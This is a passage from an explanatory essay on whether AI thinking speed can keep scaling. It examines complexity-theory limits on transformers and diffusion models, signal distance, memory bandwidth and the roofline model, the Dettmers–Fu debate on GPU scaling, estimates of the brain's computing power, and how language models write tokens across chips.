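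According to two further theorems, a transformer whose chain of thought may grow as a power of n can solve every problem in P. The theorems prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, tested models without such a written record. One test used short programs with conditional jumps, in which whether an instruction runs depends on the results of earlier ones. The accuracy of transformers dropped sharply as the chain of dependent instructions grew. A one-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input item by item and updates an internal state each time, handled much longer chains. These results fit the theory, but a model can also fail because training never finds a solution that its layers could represent, as Keiblinger, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, acknowledges.

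A transformer's need for a long chain of thought doesn't show that the problem itself needs one. In the cup game, a model that writes down every order takes 1,024 steps to solve a problem with a depth of ten. Liu and colleagues cite Merrill and Sabharwal's result that repeating a transformer's layers about log n times is enough to solve a class of problems that includes the cup game. Some of the serial steps in current models' reasoning may therefore come from the models' design, and a different design could remove them.

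### Many steps, little depth

A process can run for many steps in sequence without gaining much depth. Diffusion models, for example, generate an image or a text by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a diffusion model whose network performs a TC⁰ computation at each step can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with an unlimited number of steps.

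The proof starts from an existing result about how quickly the output approaches the correct distribution. With T steps, the error is at most:

c × [(d/T)(log T)³ + ε√(log T)]

Here c is a constant, d measures the number of independent ways a correct output can vary, and ε is the network's average error in estimating how to remove the noise. If d stays the same and ε stays small as problems get larger, some fixed number of steps keeps the total error below one half for problems of every size. A fixed number of passes through a network of fixed depth has a fixed total depth. A majority vote among many parallel runs then makes the answer reliable.

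By the theorem, a suitable shallow circuit exists for each problem size, though finding it could take exponential time. The theorem also fits with practical results from studies that Liu and colleagues cite, in which image quality stopped improving at about 300 steps and a diffusion language model performed about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

The theorem may not apply when the output grows with the problem, because d may grow too. This could happen when a diffusion model writes out a long argument. Liu and colleagues suggest that their theorem may explain why diffusion language models do worse on longer outputs, but longer outputs are where its assumptions are most doubtful. The theorem also doesn't cover a network trained for something other than removing noise, and such a network could in principle carry out any computation.

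### How much of reasoning is inherently serial?

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory concerns the general case. A problem is inherently serial if no fast parallel method solves every instance of it, but typical instances may be much easier. For example, if one input to an "or" gate is 1, the output is 1 whatever the other input is. The longest chain of gates that must be evaluated in order in a typical circuit may therefore be shorter than the circuit's depth.

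Guessing intermediate results can also shorten a chain of dependent steps, as branch prediction does inside a processor. If a reasoner can guess each result with 90% accuracy, it will guess ten in a row correctly about 35% of the time, and processors can check all ten steps at once. With 10% accuracy, the chance is one in ten billion. So guessing helps a great deal with routine reasoning but hardly at all when each step is hard to predict. Liu and colleagues make the related point that guessing whole sequences in parallel takes exponentially more computation as the sequences get longer.

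A learner may also need fewer serial steps if it accepts a decent strategy instead of the best one, because it can then use cruder estimates. But approximation doesn't always help, as Liu and colleagues prove with a decision problem in which an agent must choose between a logic circuit and a simple chain of gates. The agent's reward depends on how deep into the chosen structure it can find gates that output 1, so to choose well it must judge how far the 1s reach in the circuit. Kirousis and Spirakis proved in 1988 that estimating this even to within a fixed factor is P-complete. Unless P equals NC, then, no fast parallel method can guarantee even a roughly optimal choice. The problem is artificial, however, and the theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary decisions resemble it.

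The proofs support the claim that, if P differs from NC, some families of reasoning problems have no fast parallel algorithm that solves every instance. They do not establish the stronger claim that reasoning in general is inherently serial. They also concern models that have finished learning. Liu and colleagues report that they tried to extend the theory to training and failed.

Such theorems also cannot show how deep a particular piece of thinking is. They describe how depth grows as problems become larger, but an AI that designs chips would face problems of a particular size. If a design decision took 10¹⁵ operations, it could in principle use up to a billion processors at a depth of a million, but only a thousand at a depth of a trillion. Liu and colleagues call for experiments that vary the ratio of serial to parallel computation on real tasks, and researchers have begun to compare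 long chains of thought with many parallel attempts, as a later section describes.

Different parts of the same intellectual task can also have very different depths. A thousand processors can check a thousand-line formal proof at the same time, each confirming that one line follows from earlier ones. But finding the proof may have required a long series of ideas, each suggested by the failure of the last.

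## How do memory and distance limit parallel computing?

The limits set by work and depth leave out the time and energy needed to move data, both of which increase with distance. More hardware takes up more space, so a larger machine may need longer for each step that uses all of its parts.

The computer scientists Anderson and Snyder analysed four algorithms, both for a machine with a shared memory that every processor can reach in the same short time and for one in which each processor has its own memory. Some algorithms that are optimal under the shared-memory model cannot run on any physical parallel computer, and programs based on them do worse than programs designed for separate memories. Anderson and Snyder attribute this to the model's assumption that every use of the shared memory takes one unit of time.

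### How far a signal can travel in one step

Light covers about 30 cm in a nanosecond, or 10 cm in one cycle of a 3 GHz clock. A processor can therefore get a reply within one cycle only from something within 5 cm. Signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in optical fibre, and much more slowly in the thin wires on a chip. A message sent through fibre across a 100-metre data centre takes at least 500 nanoseconds, or 1,500 clock cycles.

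Vitányi (1987), in *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers*, derives a general limit from geometry. The tightest way to pack n processors is in a ball. If each takes up one unit of volume, the radius of the ball is:

R = (3n/4π)^(1/3)

Wherever in the ball the final result appears, at least one processor is a distance R or more away. If the result depends on every processor, the time to produce it must therefore grow at least as fast as n^(1/3). Adding numbers in pairs takes only log n rounds, but in a large machine data must travel a long way in some of those rounds.

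Suppose each processor, with its memory and cooling, fills a one-litre cube. The cube is 10 cm wide, so light travels the width of one processor per clock cycle.

| Processors | Rounds of adding in pairs | Cycles for light to cross the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 13 |
| 1 million | 20 | 62 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 620 |

Distance becomes the larger of the two at about 10,000 processors. Smaller processors raise that number, to around 75 million if each is 1 cm wide. Heat increases distances further because it has to escape through the surface of the machine. Chips and data centres are therefore much wider than they are tall, and the width of a flat machine grows with the square root of n.

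Problems in the class NC have parallel solutions whose running time grows only as a power of log n, where n is the input size. Vitányi concludes that no physical machine can achieve this. If a solution uses nᵃ processors, its running time must grow at least as fast as n^(a/3). He answers the objection that this matters only for very large machines by saying that the theory of NC is itself only about large n. That is a fair answer in theory, but engineers still need to know how large a machine must be before the limit matters.

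A limit for a fixed amount of work comes from Fisher (1988), in *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think*. For a problem with I inputs, K outputs and T operations on a machine with d dimensions, he proves that, leaving out constant factors:

time ≥ max(I^(1/d), K^(1/d), T^(1/(d+1)))

The last term follows from how far a signal can travel. In t steps, a signal in three-dimensional space can reach about t³ processors. Each can perform at most t operations, for a total of about t⁴, so T operations need at least about T^(1/4) steps. For example, multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices by the standard method takes about a trillion multiplications. An idealised machine with a trillion processors would need about 15 steps, whereas Fisher's limit is about 1,000 steps in three dimensions and 10,000 on a flat machine.

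Beyond a certain size, adding processors to such a machine makes it slower. Suppose the litre-sized processors already hold equal shares of a trillion numbers and must add them all up. Each processor adds up its share at one addition per cycle, then sends the subtotal to the centre. A million processors need about a million cycles, nearly all of them for addition. Three billion need about 1,200 cycles, most of them for travel. A trillion processors, each with a single number, would need about 6,200 cycles.

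These limits don't turn a parallel problem into a serial one. Three billion processors still finish the sum almost a billion times sooner than one would. Distance also hardly matters if processors can work for a second or so between messages. It matters most in a long chain of steps that each combine results from the whole machine. A million such steps in the 100-metre data centre take at least half a second, however fast its chips are. (Communication between chips also limits how quickly developers can train a model, as a later section describes.)

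Large machines also need long wires. No more than an eighth of the processors in a ball can lie within half its radius of any one of them, so most pairs are far apart. The Connection Machine, a parallel computer of the 1980s, had 65,536 simple processors on 4,096 chips. Each chip had direct links to 12 others, so a message could reach any chip in at most 12 hops. *Communications Architecture in the Connection Machine System* (1987) acknowledges that instantaneous, unlimited communication is obviously impossible and designers have to compromise. Vitányi proves that in a network of this type with k links per chip, the average link length is at least 7R/(16k), where R is the radius of the ball containing the chips. For the Connection Machine this minimum is less than the width of a chip, so it was no obstacle. For a billion chips it would be more than seven widths.

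### The memory hierarchy

Caches shorten the distance that frequently used data travels, and a typical processor has three levels of them. The first holds tens of kilobytes and takes about five cycles to return data, the second holds a megabyte or two and takes about 15, and the third holds tens of megabytes and takes about 50. Main memory, on separate chips, holds many gigabytes and takes a few hundred cycles. Dettmers (2025) points out in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that all three caches use the same technology. The second and third are slower because they are larger, so the data in them is farther from the core.

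This arrangement works well for programs with good locality, which mostly use data that is already nearby. But even occasional fetches from main memory can limit a program's speed. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) recounts a 1995 argument by William Wulf and Sally McKee, who coined the term "memory wall". Suppose a processor finds 80% of its data in the cache, so one operation in five needs main memory. If each fetch takes more than five cycles, faster arithmetic won't make the program faster.

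Processors reduce the effect of memory latency by fetching many items at once, but only if they know in advance which items they will need. In some chains of lookups, each result gives the location of the next. A million such lookups in main memory, at 80 nanoseconds each, take 80 milliseconds. A million dependent additions at 3 GHz, one per cycle, take a third of a millisecond. Memory latency therefore limits the serial speed of such chains far more than clock speed does.

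Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. Gholami and colleagues compare server hardware over about 20 years:

| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 3.0-fold | 60,000-fold |
| Bandwidth of main memory | 1.6-fold | 100-fold |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4-fold | 30-fold |

Del Sozzo and colleagues found a similar gap between the doubling times of memory bandwidth and arithmetic in NVIDIA's chips. Between the K20X and the B200, bandwidth rose only 32-fold, from 250 to 8,000 gigabytes per second, while peak arithmetic rose 5,000-fold. Shorter numbers make up for part of the difference, since the B200 can fetch about 256 times as many four-bit numbers per second as the K20X can fetch 32-bit numbers.

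*Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020) gives a much lower growth rate for main memory, 7% a year since the 1980s. That is probably the rate for latency, which Gholami and colleagues describe as even harder to improve than bandwidth. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) calls the memory wall a "perennial challenge" and predicts that communication will dominate as models spread across many chips.

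### When bandwidth sets the speed

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it fetches from memory. The roofline model uses it to estimate the highest speed the program can reach on a given chip:

operations per second ≤ min(peak arithmetic, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph, the limit rises with intensity and then becomes flat. NVIDIA's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, so its limit becomes flat at 989/3.35, or about 295 operations per byte. Bandwidth limits programs below that intensity, and arithmetic limits those above it.

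Two jobs both use a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix of 16-bit numbers, which takes up 200 megabytes. One multiplies the matrix by a vector, a single column of 10,000 numbers. The other multiplies it by a second matrix of the same size.

| | Matrix times vector | Matrix times matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 200 million | 2 trillion |
| Data to move | 200 MB | 600 MB |
| Operations per byte | 1 | 3,300 |
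| Time for the arithmetic | 0.2 microseconds | 2 milliseconds |
| Time to move the data | 60 microseconds | 0.18 milliseconds |

Multiplying a matrix by a vector uses each number in the matrix only once, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for data and reaches 0.3% of its peak speed. Doubling the number of arithmetic units would not make it faster. When the matrix is multiplied by another matrix, each number is used 10,000 times, so the chip can fetch new data while it works on the old.

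The calculation for the second job assumes that the chip fetches each number only once, which would require room for whole matrices in its fast memory. The chip needs much less room if it works on one square block of the answer at a time. If the block is b numbers wide, each number the chip fetches contributes to b results, and the intensity is about b/2. A block 590 numbers wide is enough to reach 295 operations per byte. The running totals for such a block take up 1.4 megabytes, while the H100's largest cache holds 50 megabytes.

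Large matrix multiplications suit parallel chips because their individual multiplications are independent of one another and each number is used in many of them. Many other jobs have only the first property. When a chip adds two long lists of numbers item by item, for example, all the additions are independent, but each number is used in only one of them, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

Gholami and colleagues compared two language models on an Intel server processor. BERT-Base reads all the tokens of a text at once, so it multiplies matrices by matrices. GPT-2 writes one token at a time, so it multiplies matrices by vectors. The models are about the same size and need about the same number of operations for a text of a given length. When the models processed one text at a time, GPT-2 took much longer at every length tested.

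If an artificial designer's thinking consists of steps like GPT-2's, its speed will depend on memory bandwidth rather than total computing power. At the growth rates in *AI and Memory Wall*, bandwidth rises about 1.35-fold each time arithmetic speed doubles, and figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues give almost the same result. With f at 1.35, all the doublings in the speed explosion would take a little under eight years, compared with four in Yudkowsky's version and 27 if thinking sped up only as much as clock speed. This estimate is for a single chip's memory, but a designer could also use the memory of several chips at once, which a later section examines.

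Programmers can reduce the traffic in several ways. During training, a program can discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Gholami and colleagues report that this can cut the memory for those results to as little as a fifth while adding 20% more computation. Storing a finished model's numbers in four bits can make the model up to eight times smaller and faster. Chip designers can also give up some arithmetic speed for better memory. Ordinary processors have about a tenth of the peak arithmetic speed of AI chips but do much better on jobs limited by bandwidth, because more of the chip serves as cache.

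### The energy cost of moving a number

Moving data takes energy because a circuit has to charge and discharge each wire, and a longer wire stores more charge. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts. At its peak speed, it does about 495 trillion 16-bit multiplications per second, each followed by an addition. Each multiplication and its addition therefore take at most 1.4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), including the energy for everything else the chip does. Reading one bit from the chip's main memory takes roughly 4 picojoules, or 64 for a 16-bit number, so fetching a number takes about 45 times as much energy as multiplying it and adding the result to a total.

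If the H100 had to fetch a new number for every multiplication at full speed, its memory alone would use about 32 kilowatts, more than ten household kettles use. Reusing numbers therefore saves energy as well as time. Shorter wires also save energy, which is one reason AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor.

### Dettmers, Fu and the limits of hardware

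Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, uses the cost of moving data to argue against an intelligence explosion. His essay's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper faster than they make data movement cheaper, so memory increasingly limits what chips can do.
2. The transformer is already close to the best design that physics allows.
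3. GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that help only once, such as 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and few remain. Improvements to whole racks of chips will run out in 2026 or 2027.
4. In every field, steady progress takes exponentially growing resources.
5. AI therefore has only one or two years of scaling left. A superintelligence would fill gaps in what is already possible and could not set off a runaway process.

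The first step of Dettmers's argument holds. He says a chip that performs 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ operations per second) would be easy to build but useless, because memory couldn't keep up. With the B200's bandwidth, such a chip would have to perform 1.25 million operations for each byte it moved to or from memory to stay busy. For matrix multiplication, that means working in blocks 2.5 million numbers wide, and a single block would fill more than 10 terabytes of fast memory. In general, doubling the arithmetic speed without raising the bandwidth quadruples the fast memory required. Dettmers overstates one detail, the effect of distance on data movement, which he says grows with the square of the distance. The delay in a bare wire on a chip does grow that way, but designers place amplifiers along long wires, which keeps the delay roughly proportional to length.

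The second step has less support. Dettmers argues that a transformer combines the simplest ways of doing two necessary jobs, transforming information locally and gathering it from farther away, but he doesn't calculate the physical optimum. Even a design that moves data as efficiently as possible could need far more training data or steps than another design. Gholami and colleagues point out that current networks learn from huge numbers of examples, while a person often needs only a few.

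The claim that GPUs no longer improve is wrong if taken literally. NVIDIA's V100 of 2017 already had high-bandwidth memory and special units for 16-bit matrix multiplication. The B200 of 2024 performs 18 times as many 16-bit operations per second and has nine times the bandwidth, without counting any gain from using numbers with fewer bits. It also contains two large pieces of silicon instead of one and uses more than three times as much power, so its performance per watt is about five times as high. Dettmers's own claim is about performance per dollar, for which he gives no figures. That claim is hard to test because a GPU's price depends on demand and NVIDIA's profit margin as well as manufacturing cost.

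Dettmers supports the fourth step mainly with physics, where experiments now cost billions of dollars and recent ones have left the main puzzles unsolved. But even if steady progress always takes exponentially growing resources, it can continue as long as those resources keep growing, as training computation has. Dettmers also assumes that AI systems would not make research much more productive, which proponents of an intelligence explosion dispute. He says that a superintelligence would not speed up the development of better memory, but he doesn't explain why. His case against artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do everything people can, also depends on including physical work in the definition, and he expects that work to remain too expensive to automate. A system that only designed chips and software could start a feedback loop without meeting that definition.

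Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, and a vice president at the cloud company Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic capacity. The share is often below 10% when finished models answer users. Fu argues that better software and 4-bit training could use much more of that capacity. He adds that existing models lag behind what current hardware allows, because developers trained them on older hardware, before the largest new clusters were ready.

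The 20% figure is plausible. Nesov quotes Meta's announcement that its Llama 4 Behemoth run achieved 390 trillion operations per second on each GPU with 8-bit numbers. If the GPUs were H100s, whose 8-bit peak is about 1,979 trillion, that is just under 20%. But at that rate, perfect software could speed up training only fivefold, about as much as training computation has been growing each year. Similarly, Fu's argument about newer hardware gives a good reason to expect further improvement soon, but it doesn't show that improvement can continue for long.

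The low figure for answering users leaves less room for improvement than it seems. Suppose an H100 writes answers for 16 users at once. It can use each number in the model 16 times per fetch, so its intensity is about 16 operations per byte. By the roofline model, it can then reach only 16/295, or about 5%, of its peak arithmetic speed. A chip at 5% may therefore already be running as fast as its memory allows. Storing the model in fewer bits would speed up every answer, because the chip would have less data to fetch. Serving more users at once would also use idle arithmetic capacity, but it wouldn't speed up any single answer.

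Dettmers and Fu debated their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast, in *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026). They disagree less about whether current AI is useful. Fu points out that models already help engineers write fast GPU programs, and Dettmers wrote that same month that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text.

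## What does the brain show about slow parts working in parallel?

The human brain is the best evidence that slow parts can produce intelligence if enough of them work at once. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, which is millions of times longer than one clock cycle of a modern processor. Yet people recognise faces, prove theorems and design chips. Recognition suits the brain's parallel structure because it needs few successive steps, while deliberate thought needs many more.

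### The hundred-step rule

A neuron receives signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses, some of which are stronger than others. If the combined signal is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse along a fibre to its synapses with other neurons. Each step of this kind takes around five milliseconds, so if the brain recognises something in half a second, it can take only about a hundred steps in a row.

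The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out this limit in 1982. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, calls it the 100-step rule and uses it to reject the idea that the brain works like a conventional computer, which fetches stored instructions and carries them out in turn. Such a machine built from neurons would be many orders of magnitude too slow. If remembering the taste of ham meant checking a million stored facts one by one, at five milliseconds each, it would take 83 minutes.

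Feldman illustrates the alternative with a deliberately oversimplified network. It has one unit for "ham", one for "has taste" and one for "salty", and intermediate units that become active when two of their three inputs are active. Activating "ham" and "has taste" together switches on exactly one intermediate unit, which activates "salty". The network reaches the answer in the same few steps however many other facts it holds.

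But extra neurons can't replace every step. Each eye sends about a million fibres to the brain, so using a separate neuron to detect a line between each possible pair of points would take 10¹² neurons by Feldman's count, ten times as many as the brain has.

Experiments suggest that some recognition takes far fewer than a hundred steps. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed people unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond only if a photograph contained an animal. About 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, the brain's electrical activity began to differ between photographs with animals and those without. At five to ten milliseconds per step, that is enough time for 15 to 30 steps. Some of the difference might reflect simple features, such as colour, that animal photographs tend to share. But even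 if recognition took 300 milliseconds, it could involve at most about 60 steps.

Practice doesn't seem to shorten the sequence. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks and found that they categorised new scenes as fast as the familiar ones. They infer that the visual system has a number of stages that "cannot be compressed". This limit applies to the brain's method, and another method might solve the same problem in fewer steps.

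### Short wires and memory at the synapses

The brain also avoids much of the data movement that slows chips. As Feldman points out, almost all of a conventional computer's hardware is memory that does nothing until the processor fetches something from it. In the brain, long-term memory seems to consist of synapse strengths, and each synapse applies its own strength to the signals that pass through it.

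*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the upper limit on the brain's synaptic memory at about 10¹⁴ synapses with five bits each, or roughly 60 terabytes. An H100 GPU, with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, would take about 19 seconds to fetch that much data once. Synapses don't need to fetch data, and any number of them can work at the same time.

Most of the brain's connections are short. Zheng and Meister describe the primary visual cortex, which receives signals from the eyes, as about 10,000 modules working in parallel. Each module has around 100,000 neurons in half a square millimetre of the brain's surface and analyses a small patch of the image. The retina compresses the image before sending it along the optic nerve. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can supply about 1.6 billion bits per second, while the nerve carries 100 million or less.

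Long connections are scarcer. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has around 16 billion neurons, but only about 200 million fibres join its left and right halves. Long-range signals are also slow. Thin fibres without an insulating sheath carry signals at about a metre per second or less, and the thickest insulated ones at around 100 metres per second. A commenter on the online essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives 13 metres per second for the optic nerve, and light travels more than 20 million times as fast as that.

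Such slow signals are less of a problem in the brain than they would be in a computer because neurons are slow too. At 13 metres per second, a signal covers 6.5 cm during a five-millisecond step, so it can travel the length of the brain in two or three steps. By comparison, light in optical fibre takes 1,500 clock cycles to cross the 100-metre data centre from the previous section. Short wires also save energy, and the brain uses about 20 watts, compared with up to 700 for an H100.

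### One thought at a time

At five milliseconds per step, the brain can take a hundred steps in a row in half a second. That may be enough to recognise an animal, but proving a difficult theorem takes longer. An hour of thought allows 720,000 steps in a row, and a career of 80,000 working hours allows about 58 billion. These are upper limits, since many steps may not depend on earlier ones, but learning and invention often do run in sequence, as the search for a proof does.

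People also find it hard to make two decisions at once. In a typical experiment, a participant must respond to a tone and then, a moment later, to a letter. The response to the letter takes longer when the interval is shorter, as if one decision had to wait for the other. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. Zheng and Meister cite it as evidence that the brain's central processing "appears to be strictly serial". They add that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although a player who could examine many at once would have a powerful advantage.

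Zheng and Meister also estimate that human behaviour conveys only about ten bits of information per second, while the senses take in about a billion. A fast typist produces ten characters per second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. One champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits per second. Other activities in their table range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

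*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that these rates count only information that affects the result of a task. Pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. The rates therefore don't measure how much the brain computes or how many steps it takes. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and picks one of 32 legal moves conveys at most five bits, or less than 0.01 bits per second, however much thinking went into the choice.

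Huge numbers of neurons work in parallel on each decision, so the brain as a whole isn't strictly serial, even though the refractory period shows that two decisions interfere with each other. This interference doesn't show that the tasks themselves are inherently serial either. Zheng and Meister suggest that the restriction on handling several decisions at once goes back to early animals, whose nervous systems steered them towards food. An animal can move in only one direction at a time, so it didn't need to follow several paths at once, and abstract thought may have inherited the same design. Software needn't share this restriction, and chess programs can already examine many moves at once.

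### Does intelligence need much serial speed?

The brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible without fast steps. It can complete only about 17 million steps in a row in a day, compared with the 10¹⁴ that Yudkowsky estimated for a processor. A 3 GHz clock completes as many cycles in about 19 seconds as the brain can complete sequential steps in an 80,000-hour career.

But the brain does a great deal of work in parallel at each step. If it performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common estimate, it performs five trillion in each five-millisecond step. A processor that performed one operation per cycle at 3 GHz would take 28 minutes to complete one step, and about 46 hours to complete half a second of recognition. A system with little serial speed can be intelligent only if it has enough parallel hardware to make up for it.

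Parallel hardware could also, in principle, make this kind of thinking much faster. On the same estimate, half a second of recognition has a work W of 5 × 10¹⁴ operations and a depth D of about 100, so W/D is five trillion operations per step. An H100 performs about 560,000 operations per cycle, so one neural step could keep about nine million H100s busy for a full cycle. An artificial designer that thought this way could keep f, its gain in thinking speed per doubling of computing power, close to 2 through many doublings. This assumes that operations within a step are independent and that communication takes no time. On a real machine, communication would limit the gain much sooner.

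Despite the brain's example, serial speed can still matter to a designer who wants to finish sooner. An invention that takes a billion neural steps in a row needs about 1,400 hours of thought if nothing can shorten the steps or reduce their number. Yudkowsky points out that people could never use the gains from agriculture, science or computers to "speed up their neurons". He argues that an AI could reinvest its gains in faster processing, among other improvements, and so should progress much more sharply than people have. But human history is also evidence that a civilisation can advance a long way without thinking faster, by accumulating knowledge, people and tools, even if it takes thousands of years.

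### Why gigahertz chips don't think ten million times faster

A 1 GHz clock ticks ten million times as often as a synapse that passes on 100 signals per second. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues against concluding that AI thinks faster by anything like that factor, because no useful computation finishes in one clock cycle. The essay's figures for NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100, give these times:

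| Operation on an A100 | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| One clock cycle | 0.7 nanoseconds |
| Fetching data from the first cache | 20 nanoseconds |
| Fetching data from the second cache | 140 to 250 nanoseconds |
| The quickest matrix multiplication | 4.5 microseconds |
| A matrix multiplication that uses the chip efficiently | 100 microseconds |
| One pass through a 100-layer language model | 20 milliseconds |

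The last row assumes two matrix multiplications per layer, each needing the result of the one before. Since each pass produces one token, the model could write 50 tokens per second. This rate is a limit only if the operator wants to use the chip efficiently, although the essay treats it as a practical limit. Two hundred of the quickest multiplications would take only 0.9 milliseconds, and some current systems write much faster than 50 tokens per second, as the next section describes.

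The table also allows a fairer comparison of serial speed. If one matrix multiplication corresponds to one five-millisecond neural step, the A100 is between 50 and 1,100 times as fast per step. This is only a rough guide because the two steps don't do the same job, but the advantage is far smaller than ten million times.

Most of what remains of the advantage disappears if a single chip has to do all of the brain's work. An H100 has the equivalent of about 280,000 units that can each multiply and add once per cycle, while the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. To imitate them, each unit would have to do the work of about 360 million synapses, one after another. At 1.755 GHz, this would take 0.2 seconds, so the unit could update each synapse five times per second. Neurons in the cortex typically fire only a few times per second, so the chip and the brain would run at about the same speed. Each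 would perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, counting multiplication and addition separately.

The ratio varies with the task because the brain can't use its synapses equally well for everything. One commenter on the essay estimates that computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people do, but that a language model at 50 tokens per second writes only about 20 times as fast as a person types.

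Another participant, an engineer who works on AI chips, argues that hardware could run a brain-like network about a million times as fast as the brain if every connection had its own arithmetic unit. For a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), he calculates that this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. That figure should be about twice as large, because he counts a multiplication and its addition as one operation, while NVIDIA counts them as two. His example also needs a clock of 6 to 10 GHz, several times the H100's rate.

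A reply to the engineer raises the problem of distance. At the density he assumes, 10¹⁵ units would cover about two square kilometres. If a signal had to cross the whole machine in every cycle, the speed of light would limit the clock to roughly 300 kHz, about 300 times the 1 kHz he assumes for the brain. He answers that the machine would consist of many chips with separate clocks, and that each group of chips would calculate one layer and pass on the results through optical links. Signals would then not have to cross the whole machine in every cycle, but data would still have to travel from layer to layer. He doesn't expect anyone to build it, because slower machines that share their arithmetic units are a better use of money.

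### How much computing does the brain do?

The ratio of 1 depends on the estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is very uncertain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and found no consensus. He considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible and thinks 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. He sees a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

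| Operations per second needed to match the brain | H100s needed for human speed | Speed of one H100 relative to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | a hundredth of one | 100 times as fast |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | about the same |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | a hundredth |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | a millionth |

The most common method of estimating the brain's computing speed multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which signals pass through them. An estimate from 1989 is based on 10¹⁵ synapses and ten signals per second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations per second. Another method starts with a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs a billion calculations per second to do the retina's job, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A third method uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit, which limits a 20-watt brain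 to about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations per second.

The answers differ so much partly because nobody knows how much of the brain's biology matters. Dettmers's 2015 estimate of about 10²¹ included possible computations within the branches of each neuron. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that simulating every molecule would take about 4 × 10²⁹. Even simple nervous systems remain hard to model. Biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but according to Carlsmith nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

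Carlsmith also warns against treating any such figure as the brain's "equivalent" in computing power. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough for such a bridge, but a better design might need fewer. Similarly, a program that worked differently from the brain might do its job with far fewer operations, and a single chip could then think faster than a person.

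His estimates also assume that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he had no room to store 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths, so the program had to regenerate the connections at every time step. Even the 60 terabytes from Zheng and Meister's upper limit would fill the main memory of about 780 H100s. Together, these chips could do enough arithmetic to run the 10¹⁵-operation brain 780 times as fast as a person thinks. But each chip needs 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of memory, so it can do this only about 42 times per second. At five signals per synapse per second, the simulated brain would think only about eight times as fast as a person, even if communication between the chips took no time.

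## Can more chips make one AI model think faster?

The simulated brain in the previous section ran slowly because its chips had to read their whole memory for every step. A language model has a similar problem each time it writes a token. More chips help because each one has less to read, but they have to exchange results many times per token. Beyond a certain number of chips, these exchanges take up most of the time, and adding chips no longer makes the model faster.

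### How a model writes a token

In each pass, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and a program picks one according to those probabilities. The model can't start on the following token until the program has picked this one, because the new token is part of its next input. But the model can process all the tokens in a user's question at the same time, as it does with a text in training, because they are already available.

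A large model's parameters, also called weights, don't fit in a GPU's cache, so the chip has to fetch them from main memory again for each token. Many recent models divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few experts per token. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for any one token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*.

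Because writing a token means multiplying matrices by vectors, reading the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic. If several chips each hold an equal share of every matrix, then:

time per token ≈ weight bytes / (number of chips × bandwidth per chip) + communication time

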